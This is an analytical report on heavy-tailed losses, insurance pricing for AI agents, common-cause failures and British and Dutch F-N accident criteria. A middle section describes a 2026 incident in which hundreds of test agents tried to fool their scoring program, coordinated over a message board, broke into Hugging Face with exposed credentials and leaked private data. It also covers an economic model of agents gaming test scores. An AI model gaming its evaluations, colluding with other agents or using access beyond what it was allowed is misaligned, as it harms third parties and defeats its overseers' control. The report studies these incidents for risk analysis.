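Suppose five losses exceed a $1 million threshold: $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2.5 million, $5 million and $40 million. The natural logarithms of their ratios to the threshold average 1.36, so α is about 0.74 and the mean is infinite. If a register missed the $40 million loss, the average would fall to 0.78 and α would rise to about 1.28, giving a finite mean of $4.5 million.

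The standard error of the estimated exponent α is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of losses above the threshold. Distinguishing an exponent of 0.9 from 1 therefore takes about 400 such losses. No register of AI agent incidents has anywhere near that many losses with a known cost.

### Estimates from the sizes of data breaches

Older studies counted stolen or exposed personal records, which victims report more often than costs. In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) analyzed 956 incidents from 2000 to 2008, mostly in the United States. Above about 70,000 records, breach sizes followed a Pareto law with an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. Smaller breaches were less common than the law predicts. They attribute this shortfall to incomplete reporting, because criminals had infected millions of home computers and the data included hardly any of the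 resulting thefts.

The exponent stayed the same while the number of reported breaches rose steeply until July 2006, and it didn't differ noticeably among companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions. Maillart and Sornette also point out that with an exponent of 0.7, the total number of stolen records grows more than proportionally with time, even if breaches arrive at a constant rate. Doubling the observation period multiplies the total by about 2.7.

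Wheatley and colleagues merged two databases and analysed the 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records reported from January 2007 to April 2015. These made up less than 10% of the breaches but over 99% of the stolen records. The number of large breaches per year was stable, but the tail exponent fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, so the tail became heavier. In the 2015 model, a breach of more than 50,000 records has a 10% chance of exceeding 10 million. The analysis excluded almost 40% of the breaches in the databases because their size was unknown.

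### The lognormal alternative

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, analysed 2,253 American breaches made public between 2005 and 2015 and reached a different conclusion. They tried more than 20 distributions and could reject all of them except the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. A lognormal always has a finite mean, and its frequency–severity curve bends downwards on logarithmic axes instead of staying straight. They also found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent.

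The two groups fitted different parts of the data. Edwards and colleagues included breaches of every size, so their test mostly measured how well the lognormal curve matched the many small and medium ones. The largest breaches in their data depart from that curve. Wheatley and colleagues excluded breaches below 50,000 records, and a lognormal curve can look almost straight over a limited range.

Lognormal and Pareto distributions can look similar, as an invented example shows. The lognormal has a median of 1,000 records and a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten. The Pareto has an exponent of 0.7 and is set to match the lognormal at 100,000 records.

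| Records exposed | Lognormal, per 100,000 breaches | Pareto, per 100,000 breaches |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100,000 | 9,121 | 9,121 |
| At least 1 million | 2,275 | 1,820 |
| At least 10 million | 383 | 363 |
| At least 100 million | 43 | 72 |
| At least 1 billion | 3 | 14 |

For breaches of up to 10 million records, it would take a large sample to tell the lognormal and the Pareto law apart. At a billion records, the Pareto law predicts nearly five times as many breaches as the lognormal. Henderson and colleagues had the same difficulty with their claims. The lognormal fitted slightly better on average, but not by enough to settle the question. They kept the Pareto law because they wanted a worst case.

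The expected loss can be hard to measure even when the mean is finite. The mean of this lognormal is about 389,000 records, or 389 times the median, and half of it comes from breaches of more than 150 million records. Only about one breach in 3,600 is that large. A dataset the size of Edwards and colleagues' would probably contain none, and its average would be far too low. An analyst with a few hundred incidents would face much the same problem with either distribution.

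### What a cap does to the expected loss

Real losses have limits, since a breach can't expose more records than exist and a company's shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. Any such limit makes the mean finite, as Wheatley and colleagues note. But when α is below 1, the mean depends mainly on where the analyst sets the limit.

If the smallest loss is 1 and any loss above the cap counts as the cap, the mean loss is 1 plus the area under the exceedance-probability curve from 1 to the cap.

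| α | Cap of 1 million | Cap of 1 billion | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6 |
| 1 | 14.8 | 21.7 | Infinite |
| 0.7 | 208 | 1,668 | Infinite |

Raising the cap from a million to a billion makes no practical difference to the expected loss at α = 1.5. At α = 0.7, it makes the expected loss eight times as large, although only about 1 loss in 16,000 reaches even the lower cap. Two analysts who agree about every recorded loss could therefore produce expected losses that differ by a factor of eight because they chose different caps.

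Estimating the cap from past losses is risky. Wheatley and colleagues found statistical evidence of a maximum breach size of about 200 million records in 2015, and expected it to grow by half within five years. They warned that a breach at an internet giant might not fit the pattern. Eling and colleagues list a 2013 Yahoo breach that affected nearly 3 billion accounts. The breach predated Wheatley and colleagues' analysis, but its full extent became public only in 2017. With their 2015 exponent, raising the maximum to 3 billion increases the expected size of a large breach from about 6 million records to 32 million.

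The statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb proposed a method for losses that have a known cap but look unlimited in the data. If L is the smallest loss and H is the cap, they convert each loss y to

z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

With L = 1 and H = 1 million, a loss of 1,000 hardly changes, while 900,000 becomes about 2.3 million and 999,999 becomes about 13.8 million. The converted losses have no upper limit, so the analyst can fit a heavy-tailed law to them, then convert back to get a finite mean for the real losses. The analyst still has to supply H. The next table compares this method with the simple cap described earlier and with the version that Wheatley and colleagues used, in which losses above the cap never happen. All three rows use α = 0.7.

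| Treatment of the cap | Mean with a cap of 1 million | Mean with a cap of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Larger losses count as the cap | 208 | 1,668 |
| Larger losses never happen | 145 | 1,167 |
| Cirillo and Taleb's conversion | 186 | 1,497 |

Changing the method changes the expected loss by less than half, while changing the cap changes it eightfold. An analyst should therefore give the expected loss for several caps and justify each one. The appropriate cap depends partly on who bears the loss. An insurer pays no more than the policy limit, and shareholders lose no more than the value of the firm, but the firm's customers may lose much more than either.

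### When sharing losses makes them worse

Insurance normally works because the average of many losses varies less than a single loss. In 2006, Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin warned that this reasoning can fail for banks' operational losses if those losses have an infinite mean.

Suppose two firms agree to split their losses equally. Together they have twice as many chances of a large loss, but a loss now has to be twice as big to cost each firm the same amount. At α = 1.5, a loss twice as big is 2.8 times as rare, so sharing cuts each firm's chance of paying any given large sum by 29%. At α = 0.7, it is only 1.6 times as rare, so sharing raises that chance by 23%. If ten firms share at α = 0.7, each firm's chance roughly doubles.

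This penalty applies to sums well below any cap on the losses. An insurer can avoid much of the problem by setting a policy limit, which leaves the customer with any loss above it. Eling and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of cyber losses are uninsured, which they attribute partly to heavy tails.

### What carries over to AI agents

No insurer has yet published a history of claims for AI agents' mistakes. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) still propose a way to price insurance for them, called trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the record of an agent's tool calls during one task. The method scores each call by multiplying its irreversibility by a combination of other factors, such as how much the call could affect. Reading a file scores zero. The scores are used to estimate the chance of failure, while the customer's exposed assets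 and the insurance contract determine the size of the claim.

In one worked example, an agent repairs a program and then changes a company's live database without a trial run. The six steps that only read files add nothing to the risk, and the database change accounts for nearly all of it. With an estimated 22% chance of failure and $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is higher, at $12,324, because its formula adds a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

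That charge also requires a finite mean loss. If losses followed a Pareto law with an exponent of 1 or less and the policy had no limit, the average of the worst 5% would be infinite, and so would the premium.

Xu and colleagues use 10,037 public cyber incidents to check that their categories of loss cover what happens in practice, and 31 public events, with losses from $812 to $2.3 billion, to check the scale of their dollar figures. They are right not to use either set to estimate how often agents will cause claims, because these older records contain no count of agents' tool calls and the organisations in them had different ways of failing.

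Their assumed severities still have a fairly light tail. For financial tasks, they use a lognormal distribution with a median of about $163,000 and a mean of $501,000. As a guide to the upper tail, they cite the $460 million that the trading firm Knight Capital lost through faulty software in 2012. Under their distribution, only about 1 claim in 17 million would be at least that large. If the upper half of losses instead followed a Pareto law with Henderson and colleagues' exponent of 0.74, about 1 claim in 700 would be. A premium can therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail, although neither figure is an estimate for real agents. In a simulated portfolio, the method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569, but the "true" losses in that test came from the researchers' own assumptions.

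Losses from agents may also be heavy-tailed, because agents work inside the same firms and on the same databases. Maillart and Sornette explain the tail of data breaches mostly by the sizes of the organisations. In their data, the size of the largest breaches grew in proportion to the number of employees to the power 1.3, so a breach ten times as large requires an organisation only 5.9 times as large. If organisations 5.9 times as large are 5.9 times as rare, the tail exponent for breach sizes is about 0.77, close to the one they measured. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that deletes or leaks whatever it can reach. Xu and colleagues likewise assume that an agent's mistakes put $2,000 of assets at risk for a customer who only lets it read files and $250,000 for one who uses it for financial work.

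This explanation is uncertain, though. Wheatley and colleagues measured organisations by market value instead of employees and found that the largest breaches grew in proportion to market value raised to the power 0.66. The same reasoning would then give an exponent of about 1.5 and a finite mean.

An exponent for stolen records applies to dollar losses only if each record costs the same, but Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the cost per record falls as breaches get larger. If a breach with ten times as many records costs only five times as much, an exponent of 0.7 for records becomes 1.0 for dollars.

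The cause of the incident also matters, because thieves look for valuable data and an agent that misunderstands an instruction doesn't. Eling and colleagues found that the tail of malicious incidents was getting heavier, while that of negligent incidents was stable or getting lighter. Agents' ordinary mistakes probably resemble the negligent incidents more closely, and attacks that use agents resemble the malicious ones. The breach studies also cover mostly irreversible leaks, so they provide little evidence about deletions that a backup can reverse.

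An analyst can therefore use these exponents as a range of assumptions to test, but not as measurements of agent losses. For a fleet with 1,000 incidents a year, a smallest loss of $100 and a cap of $100 million per incident, the expected annual loss is about $570,000 with an exponent of 1.2 and $20.8 million with an exponent of 0.7. Current data are not enough to tell which exponent better describes agent incidents.

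The firm can reduce this uncertainty by imposing a cap of its own. If its systems prevent any incident from costing more than $10,000, for example by limiting payments, the two exponents give about $400,000 and $1.1 million. The gap shrinks from a factor of 37 to less than 3, and the firm benefits without knowing the true exponent.

But the limit has to apply to the whole incident. If 1,000 copies of an agent can each spend $10,000 and all make the same mistake, the loss is $10 million. Insurers have the same problem when their customers depend on the same model. Xu and colleagues describe a scenario in which a shared failure has a 1% chance of happening and would cost each of 10 million customers an average of $50,000. The total loss would be $500 billion, and signing up more customers would increase it.

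## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: many agents, one incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in a single attack. They were running in a security test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike Xu and colleagues' scenario of one failure hitting millions of customers, this attack was not hypothetical. People keeping an incident register could record it as one incident or as 700.

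### How the attack unfolded

OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August 2026, and METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same month. METR's report draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI didn't pay METR, but it supplied about $400,000 worth of free model use and could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators had to rely on AI models to read most of the transcripts and warn that the models were often unreliable, so the counts are approximate.

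The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to fool the program that scored their answers. On 8 July they started leaving one another messages on a message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used. On 10 July, agents found exposed login details for Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the scoring worked. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Within 13 hours of first running code on one Hugging Face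 system, they had administrative access to several of the company's clusters (groups of linked computers).

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI began investigating unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July, found the connection the next day and made its role public on 21 July.

### What the companies could restore

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked the affected credentials. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. The agents had altered a private code repository, but OpenAI reports that the change never reached Hugging Face's products. All of this harm was recoverable, though recovery took a great deal of staff time.

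The exposure of information was irreversible. The agents downloaded four private code repositories and copied private files from another cybersecurity test. The owners of that test can write new files but can't make the old ones secret again. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets with apparent links to ExploitGym. Hugging Face was still checking for affected customers on 16 July.

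The agents had already used several stolen credentials. Revoking these stopped further access but didn't undo what the agents had read. They also put some private data in public repositories, where outsiders could have copied it. These leaks belong on the irreversible line of the curve even if the practical damage turns out to be small.

### One incident or 700?

Each record of the attack suggests a different count.

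| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Intrusions announced by Hugging Face | 1 |
| AI models involved | 2 |
| Hugging Face data-processing workers on which agents ran code | 41 |
| Agents that took part | About 700 |
| Events in Hugging Face's log of the attack | More than 17,000 |

Suppose an attack like this happened once in the ten years of the invented fleet's log, involved 700 agents and cost $7 million, which is also an invented figure. It can be entered as one loss of $7 million or, if the cost is divided equally among the agents, as 700 losses of $10,000.

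| Loss of at least | Incidents per year without the attack | With the attack as one incident | With the attack as 700 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1,000 | 1,000.1 | 1,070 |
| $1,000 | 100 | 100.1 | 170 |
| $10,000 | 10 | 10.1 | 80 |
| $100,000 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| $1 million | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $7 million | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The expected loss is $1.16 million a year either way. Counting the attack as 700 incidents makes $10,000 losses look eight times as common but doesn't change the right end of the curve. Counting it as one incident hardly changes the left end, but it doubles the frequency of losses of at least $1 million and extends the curve to $7 million. A firm that keeps $1 million in reserve would look safe on the 700-incident curve, even though losses from a single week could bankrupt it.

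Using the larger count also makes the estimated rate look more precise than it is. If 700 independent incidents occurred in ten years, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate would be about 65 to 75. With a single incident in ten years, the interval runs from one incident every 400 years to one every less than two years.

The OpenAI agents' decisions to join the attack were far from independent. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. OpenAI had launched at least 20,000 agents, so no more than about 3.5% of all agents joined. If each agent had decided separately with that probability, about 19 of the 533 would have joined, rather than about 480. The difference is partly because the agents that found the board were often already trying to cheat. But the impossible tasks that prompted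 them to search were also a shared cause.

Dividing the loss by 700 is artificial for another reason. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Most of the 700 would therefore have done Hugging Face no harm if they had worked separately.

A sensible rule is to merge two failures into one incident if removing one specific cause would have prevented both. Without the message board, few of the 700 agents would have had the credentials and methods they used, so the attack is one incident. The cause has to be specific, because otherwise every mistake by the same model would count as one incident. If one copy of a model deletes a file and another sends a wrong invoice in the same week, the two failures count as one incident only if an investigator can identify a specific defect that caused both.

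Some cases will still be hard to classify. On 19 July, agents on a different internal model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain control of an OpenAI system. Removing that material would have prevented this, so the rule links it to the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI was the victim this time, and the agents came from a separate test run. An editor could give both events the same incident number and record the harm to each company separately.

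Insurers face the same question when they write aggregation clauses, which define the losses that count as one event. Trout and colleagues advise them to consider naming the factors that unite AI losses into one event. Neither the insurer nor the customer can tell in advance whether combining losses or counting them separately will favour it. Suppose a policy leaves the first $50,000 of each event to the customer and pays at most $1 million per event. If 100 agents each lose $40,000, the insurer pays nothing for 100 separate events but $1 million for one combined event. If ten agents each lose $500,000, it pays $4.5 million for separate events but $1 million for a combined one.

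### The beta-factor model

Reactor engineers have used a simple formula for common-cause failures since the 1970s. Their problem was that a plant with two pumps is much safer than a plant with one only if the pumps don't fail together. The beta-factor model splits each component's failure probability, Q, into two parts:

probability of failing alone = (1 − β) × Q

probability of failing from a shared cause = β × Q

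β is the fraction of each pump's failure probability that comes from the shared cause. If each pump has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. If β is 0.1, the chance that both fail is 0.0009² + 0.0001, or about 1 in 9,900. A joint failure is then about 100 times as likely, although each pump is as reliable as before.

The same calculation applies to copies of an agent. Suppose 1,000 firms each deploy 1,000 copies, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each day. On average, 100 of the million copies fail each day. If 1% of this probability comes from a shared cause that stops all of a firm's copies at once, each firm has a one-in-a-million chance per day of losing them all.

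The average number of failures doesn't change. Copies that fail alone account for 99 failures a day, and the shared cause adds an average of one a day (1,000 deployments × 1,000 copies × one in a million). But the shared-cause failures happen 1,000 at a time, with some deployment losing all its copies about once every 1,000 days, or 2.7 years.

| Copies that fail in one deployment on the same day | Times per year if all failures are independent | Times per year if 1% of the probability is shared |
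|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 34,700 | 34,400 |
| At least 2 | 1,710 | 1,680 |
| At least 5 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| At least 10 | 0.00000000001 | 0.37 |
| All 1,000 | Practically never | 0.37 |

On a frequency–severity curve, the independent failures form a steep line that ends after a few copies. The shared cause adds a flat section that extends from there to 1,000 copies. This section may be missing from a short record, since 69% of years and 48% of two-year periods contain no shared failure.

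The same number of failures can also cost very different amounts. Suppose that one copy stopping costs $10, because the other 999 can take over its work, and that all 1,000 stopping costs $5 million, because the firm's service stops. If failures are independent, the 1,000 firms together lose $365,000 a year. With the 1% shared cause, they lose about $2.2 million, 83% of it from the shared failures.

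It also matters at what level the copies share a cause. Suppose the same one-in-a-million daily chance belongs to the model that all 1,000 firms use, instead of to each deployment separately. The average is still 100 failures a day, but all million copies fail together about once in 2,700 years. No firm could distinguish these two situations from its own log, however long or detailed, because it would lose its whole deployment equally often in both. The difference would matter a great deal to an insurer that covers all the firms.

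In the model, a shared cause affects either every copy or none, but real shared causes often affect only some. Most of the tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's test never joined the attack. Engineers have more detailed models that assign separate probabilities to two, three or more components failing together, but these need more data. The Hugging Face attack can't be used to estimate β for ordinary deployments, partly because OpenAI had turned off protections that its customers' agents have. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. METR's investigation didn't cover how well safeguards work, so OpenAI is the only source for this claim.

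### Shared causes across firms

Firms that have never dealt with one another can depend on the same model. Trout and colleagues report, citing an outside source, that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so at least one of the three must serve more than a quarter of all deployments. If an insurer has 1,000 customers who resemble the market as a whole, a fault at the largest provider could affect more than 250 of them, even if they are in different countries and industries.

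Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers track how much of their business depends on each provider and, for now, exclude losses caused by a provider's failure. An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves its customers with losses they can't prevent themselves. Insurers could do further damage by suddenly withdrawing cover. In the worst case the report describes, this worsens an economic slowdown that starts with a catastrophe causing about $100 billion in direct damage and costs several trillion dollars.

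The 80% figure measures dependence, not the chance of a shared failure. Customers of one provider may use different versions of its models and give their agents different permissions. An outage would stop most of them, whereas a flaw in handling refunds would affect only those whose agents pay refunds. The figure can also understate concentration, because firms with different model providers may still use the same cloud host or software library.

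Ordinary software has already produced shared failures on this scale. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) notes that researchers detected network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals (34%) after the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update. No AI agent caused that outage, but it shows that one supplier's mistake can reach hundreds of organisations at once without reaching most of those in a sample.

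### A formula for the common loss

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, builds the risk of a shared loss into a model of an economy. Firms in the model give computing capacity to AI agents, which use some of it for an unauthorised task, such as raising a test score without doing the intended work. The probability that the whole economy suffers a common loss is

q(X) = 1 − e^(−ξX)

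X is the total capacity that agents at all firms divert to unauthorised tasks, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how strongly the risk responds to X.

The formula follows from three assumptions. Harmful incidents arrive independently, at an average rate of λX. Each has the same probability, s, of spreading to everyone, so the average number that spread is sλX, written ξX. One such incident is enough to cause the common loss, and further ones don't make it larger. The chance that no incident spreads is e^(−ξX), so the chance that at least one does is 1 − e^(−ξX).

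If ξX is 0.01, the probability of a common loss is about 1%, and doubling the diversion doubles it to about 2%. If ξX is 5, the probability is already 99.3%, so more diversion can hardly raise it. When ξX is low, a firm has little reason to act alone. If 1,000 firms contribute equally to a ξX of 0.01 and one of them stops all diversion by its own agents, the risk to every firm, including that one, falls only from 0.995% to 0.994%.

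In Pinter's model, the risk of a common loss can also reinforce itself. When a common loss is more likely, agents can expect less profit from useful work, but their test scores don't fall, so they divert more capacity, which raises the risk again. Price changes counteract this. As agents do less useful work, firms hire fewer people, wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. With one set of illustrative values, the economy can settle with agents diverting about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity, for which the formula gives a probability of common loss of about 14%, 83% or 99%, respectively.

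Those values show only that several outcomes are possible. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied a single outcome with low diversion and little feedback. This is weak evidence because the answers are opinions. Agents that try to fool a scoring program fit Pinter's idea of diversion closely, but the formula leaves out honest mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong database while doing its assigned work.

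The independence assumption fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because the agents there shared what they found. Suppose that, on average, 0.5 incidents a year spread to the whole economy. If they arrive independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 39%. If they come in groups of ten with a common cause, the average is the same but the chance falls to about 5%. In that case, the formula would overstate how often a loss from a common cause happens. It could also understate the size of the loss, because it treats ten spreading incidents as no worse than one.

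### One fix for every copy

One fix can correct a defect in every copy that has it. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the family of internal models behind most of the attack, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. It didn't have to correct 700 agents one by one. At Hugging Face, closing a flaw likewise shut out every agent that relied on it.

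This is a large advantage for defects that cause a steady stream of separate failures. If an update halves the failure rate of the million hypothetical copies, it prevents 50 failures a day once it reaches them. With 1,000 different agents from 1,000 makers, each maker would have to find and repair its own agent's faults, and some never would.

The advantage depends on somebody noticing the problem and deciding to act. An alert on 27 June had already led OpenAI's staff to agents using an improvised message board in an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July, after an outage, and resumed testing on 7 July with new restrictions, but by the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages. Even the later shutdown missed a little-used version of the model, which OpenAI found and stopped on 29 July.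 None of these steps could make Hugging Face's private information secret again. A common fix limits how long a shared defect does harm, but it comes too late for irreversible harm that happens all at once.

Updates can also be a shared cause of failure, as the hospitals discovered. A provider can reduce this risk by trying each update on a few copies first. Suppose an update would prevent 100 failures a day among the million copies but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping every copy it reaches. Immediate release would stop an average of 1,000 copies. A one-day trial on 1% of the copies would stop an average of ten, and the delay would allow 99 failures among the rest, for a total of 109. If the chance of a bad update were only 1 in 100,000, immediate release would stop an average of ten copies and the trial would allow about 99 failures, so immediate release would be better. This comparison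 treats a stopped copy and an ordinary failure as equally bad. If the ordinary failures leak private data while a stopped copy only needs a restart, the case for immediate release is stronger.

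## Limits on large accidents in British, Dutch and AI rules

Even with a reliable frequency–severity curve, someone still has to decide what accident frequency is too high for each size. For chemical plants, British and Dutch regulators set these limits by drawing a criterion line on the F-N plot and comparing each plant's curve with it. Recent AI laws and company policies also have specific provisions for very large accidents, but most of them specify a size without a frequency limit.

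### The British criterion

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its limit in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The number comes from a decision about Canvey Island on the Thames, where industrial installations stand near homes. Parliament discussed studies of the danger there, and ministers decided that it was just tolerable after some improvements. HSE turned that decision into a guideline for other major industrial sites.

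HSE asked readers to apply the number with common sense and warned that it might not suit other kinds of accident, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. For new housing near an existing plant, HSE starts instead from the yearly risk to one hypothetical resident, because refusing planning permission costs much less than altering a plant.

One point on the plot can't judge a whole curve. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of sites that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, therefore assumed a line through the point with a slope of −1:

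F = 0.01/N per year

F is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. The guidance put a second boundary 100 times lower, below which the risk is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means taking every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 people. That chance is half the limit, so the plant falls in the middle region. A new valve would halve the chance, saving an average of 0.0025 lives a year. HSE's guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is about £4,100 a year, or £124,000 over 30 years. The guidance also mentions a suggested maximum cost-to-benefit ratio of 10. At that ratio, the operator would have to install the valve unless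 it cost more than about £1.2 million.

### The Dutch line and its slope

The Dutch line for industrial sites is much stricter. It applies to accidents that kill ten or more people:

F = 10⁻³/N² per year

At N = 10, the limit is 10⁻³/100 = 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000 per year. At N = 100, it is 10⁻³/10,000 = 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 10 million. The last two columns of the table give the expected deaths per year at a site that has accidents of only one size and just meets the limit.

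| Deaths | British line | Dutch line | Expected deaths, British | Expected deaths, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The gap exists partly because the lines serve different purposes. The British line marks what is intolerable. The Dutch called theirs an "orientation value", and a local authority could approve a project above it if it gave its reasons.

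The slopes also differ. At slope −1, the tolerated average number of deaths per year is the same for every accident size, just as each size of incident cost the invented fleet about the same per year. At slope −2, an accident that kills 100 people must be 100 times as rare as one that kills ten, so the tolerated average falls as accidents get larger. This is aversion to large accidents, because 100 deaths at once count for more than 100 separate deaths. Farmer's reactor line had a slope of −1.5, between the two.

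In *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineer Niels Peter Høj converts this aversion into money to show how strong it is. A slope of −2 is equivalent to weighting an accident by the square of the number of deaths. If one death counts as a loss of 7 million Swiss francs, an accident that kills 100 people counts as 70 billion francs, although 100 separate deaths would count as only 0.7 billion. An accident that kills 1,000 counts as 7 trillion. At a slope of −3, it would count as 7,000 trillion, more than 70 times the world's yearly output.

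Some extra weight is reasonable, because a large accident can overwhelm hospitals or shut down an industry. Høj recommends estimating those indirect consequences and adding them to the loss, instead of choosing a steeper line to cover them. HSE also moved away from explicit aversion after research questioned the practice, and its guidance told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths. But HSE didn't drop the idea entirely, and its *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes its solicitor's advice that judgements about disproportionate cost should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

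### What remains of the two lines

The British figure from 2001 is best treated as a published benchmark, since it has never been a legal maximum. HSE wrote that year that it was reviewing some of its criteria, and it has since withdrawn the inspectors' guidance that extended the figure to a line. That guidance didn't give inspectors much power, because it described a policy of not enforcing risk reductions that were needed only because many people might die at once, and of asking operators to make the cheaper ones voluntarily.

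The Dutch line is no longer central to national law. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, a briefing from the Dutch public-safety institute, explained in 2020 that a new planning act would replace the test of "group risk", the Dutch name for what an F-N curve shows, with "attention areas" for fires, explosions and toxic clouds. The act and its main decree, the *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2024), took effect on 1 January 2024. An attention area is a zone where people indoors may not be protected from an accident without extra measures, according to the government memo *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023). Local authorities decide what to do about the risk there.

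Many Dutch authorities have gone back to the old line, the orientation value. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024) requires group risk to be calculated for any project in an attention area that could plausibly exceed this value. The consultancy DGMR (2025) reports that more and more municipalities are writing their own policies, which mainly address how high the group risk is. Earlier assessments also covered how much a project would change it. The rules could change again, because the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's draft decree, *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (2026), would add safety rules.

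### Can a line give consistent verdicts?

Evans and Verlander (1997) raised a more basic objection in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, arguing that criterion lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions however strict they are.

The unreasonable decisions arise because a curve fails if it crosses the line at any point, however low the rest of the curve is. Høj compares two plants under the line F = 0.01/N. The first has only one kind of accident and touches the line at one point, so it causes an expected 0.01 deaths per year. The second has accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths and touches the line all the way along, so it causes an expected 0.075 deaths per year. Both plants pass, although the second kills 7.5 times as many people on average. If the first plant's accidents became 10% more frequent, it would fail with 0.011 expected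 deaths per year, while the second would still pass.

Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, illustrate the inconsistency with two systems and a line at F = 1/N per year:

| | Accidents per year | Deaths in each | Highest tolerable frequency | Frequency ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| System 2 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |

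Both systems are only just tolerable. If one owner runs both and an inspector judges them together, the limit should double to 2/N because it covers two systems. Across the pair, accidents that kill at least ten people happen 0.11 times a year against a limit of 0.2, a ratio of 0.55. Those that kill at least 100 happen 0.01 times a year against a limit of 0.02, a ratio of 0.5. The pair now seems to be well below the limit, although neither system has changed.

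The owner could use that room to let accidents at both systems become 80% more frequent. Each system would then fail on its own, but together they would pass with a ratio of 0.99, so the result would depend on whether the owner submitted one application or two. Keeping the limit at 1/N for the pair doesn't help either, because two systems that are tolerable separately would then be intolerable together, with a ratio of 1.1.

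Evans and Verlander propose limiting expected disutility instead. The regulator chooses a number for how bad an accident with N deaths is, multiplies it by the accident's frequency, and adds up the results. If the number is simply N, each of the two systems scores 1 and the pair scores 2 against a combined limit of 2. Judging the systems separately or together gives the same verdict because sums can be split and combined. A regulator who wants to give large accidents more weight can use N², which gives system 1 a score of 10 and system 2 a score of 100.

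A plant can meet this alternative limit and still exceed the line. HSE's guidance converted its line into a limit of 75,000 on expected deaths, which equals Høj's 0.075 deaths per year if the unit is a millionth of a death. A plant whose only possible accident kills 50 people could stay within that limit with one accident every 667 years, which is 7.5 times as often as the 2001 criterion allows.

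When the tail is heavy, expected disutility is also hard to estimate, like the expected loss from data breaches, and squaring the loss makes it harder. Under a Pareto law with no cap, the average squared loss is infinite at any tail exponent up to 2, while the average loss is infinite only up to 1. With a limit line, an inspector can at least check the curve at the sizes for which there is evidence.

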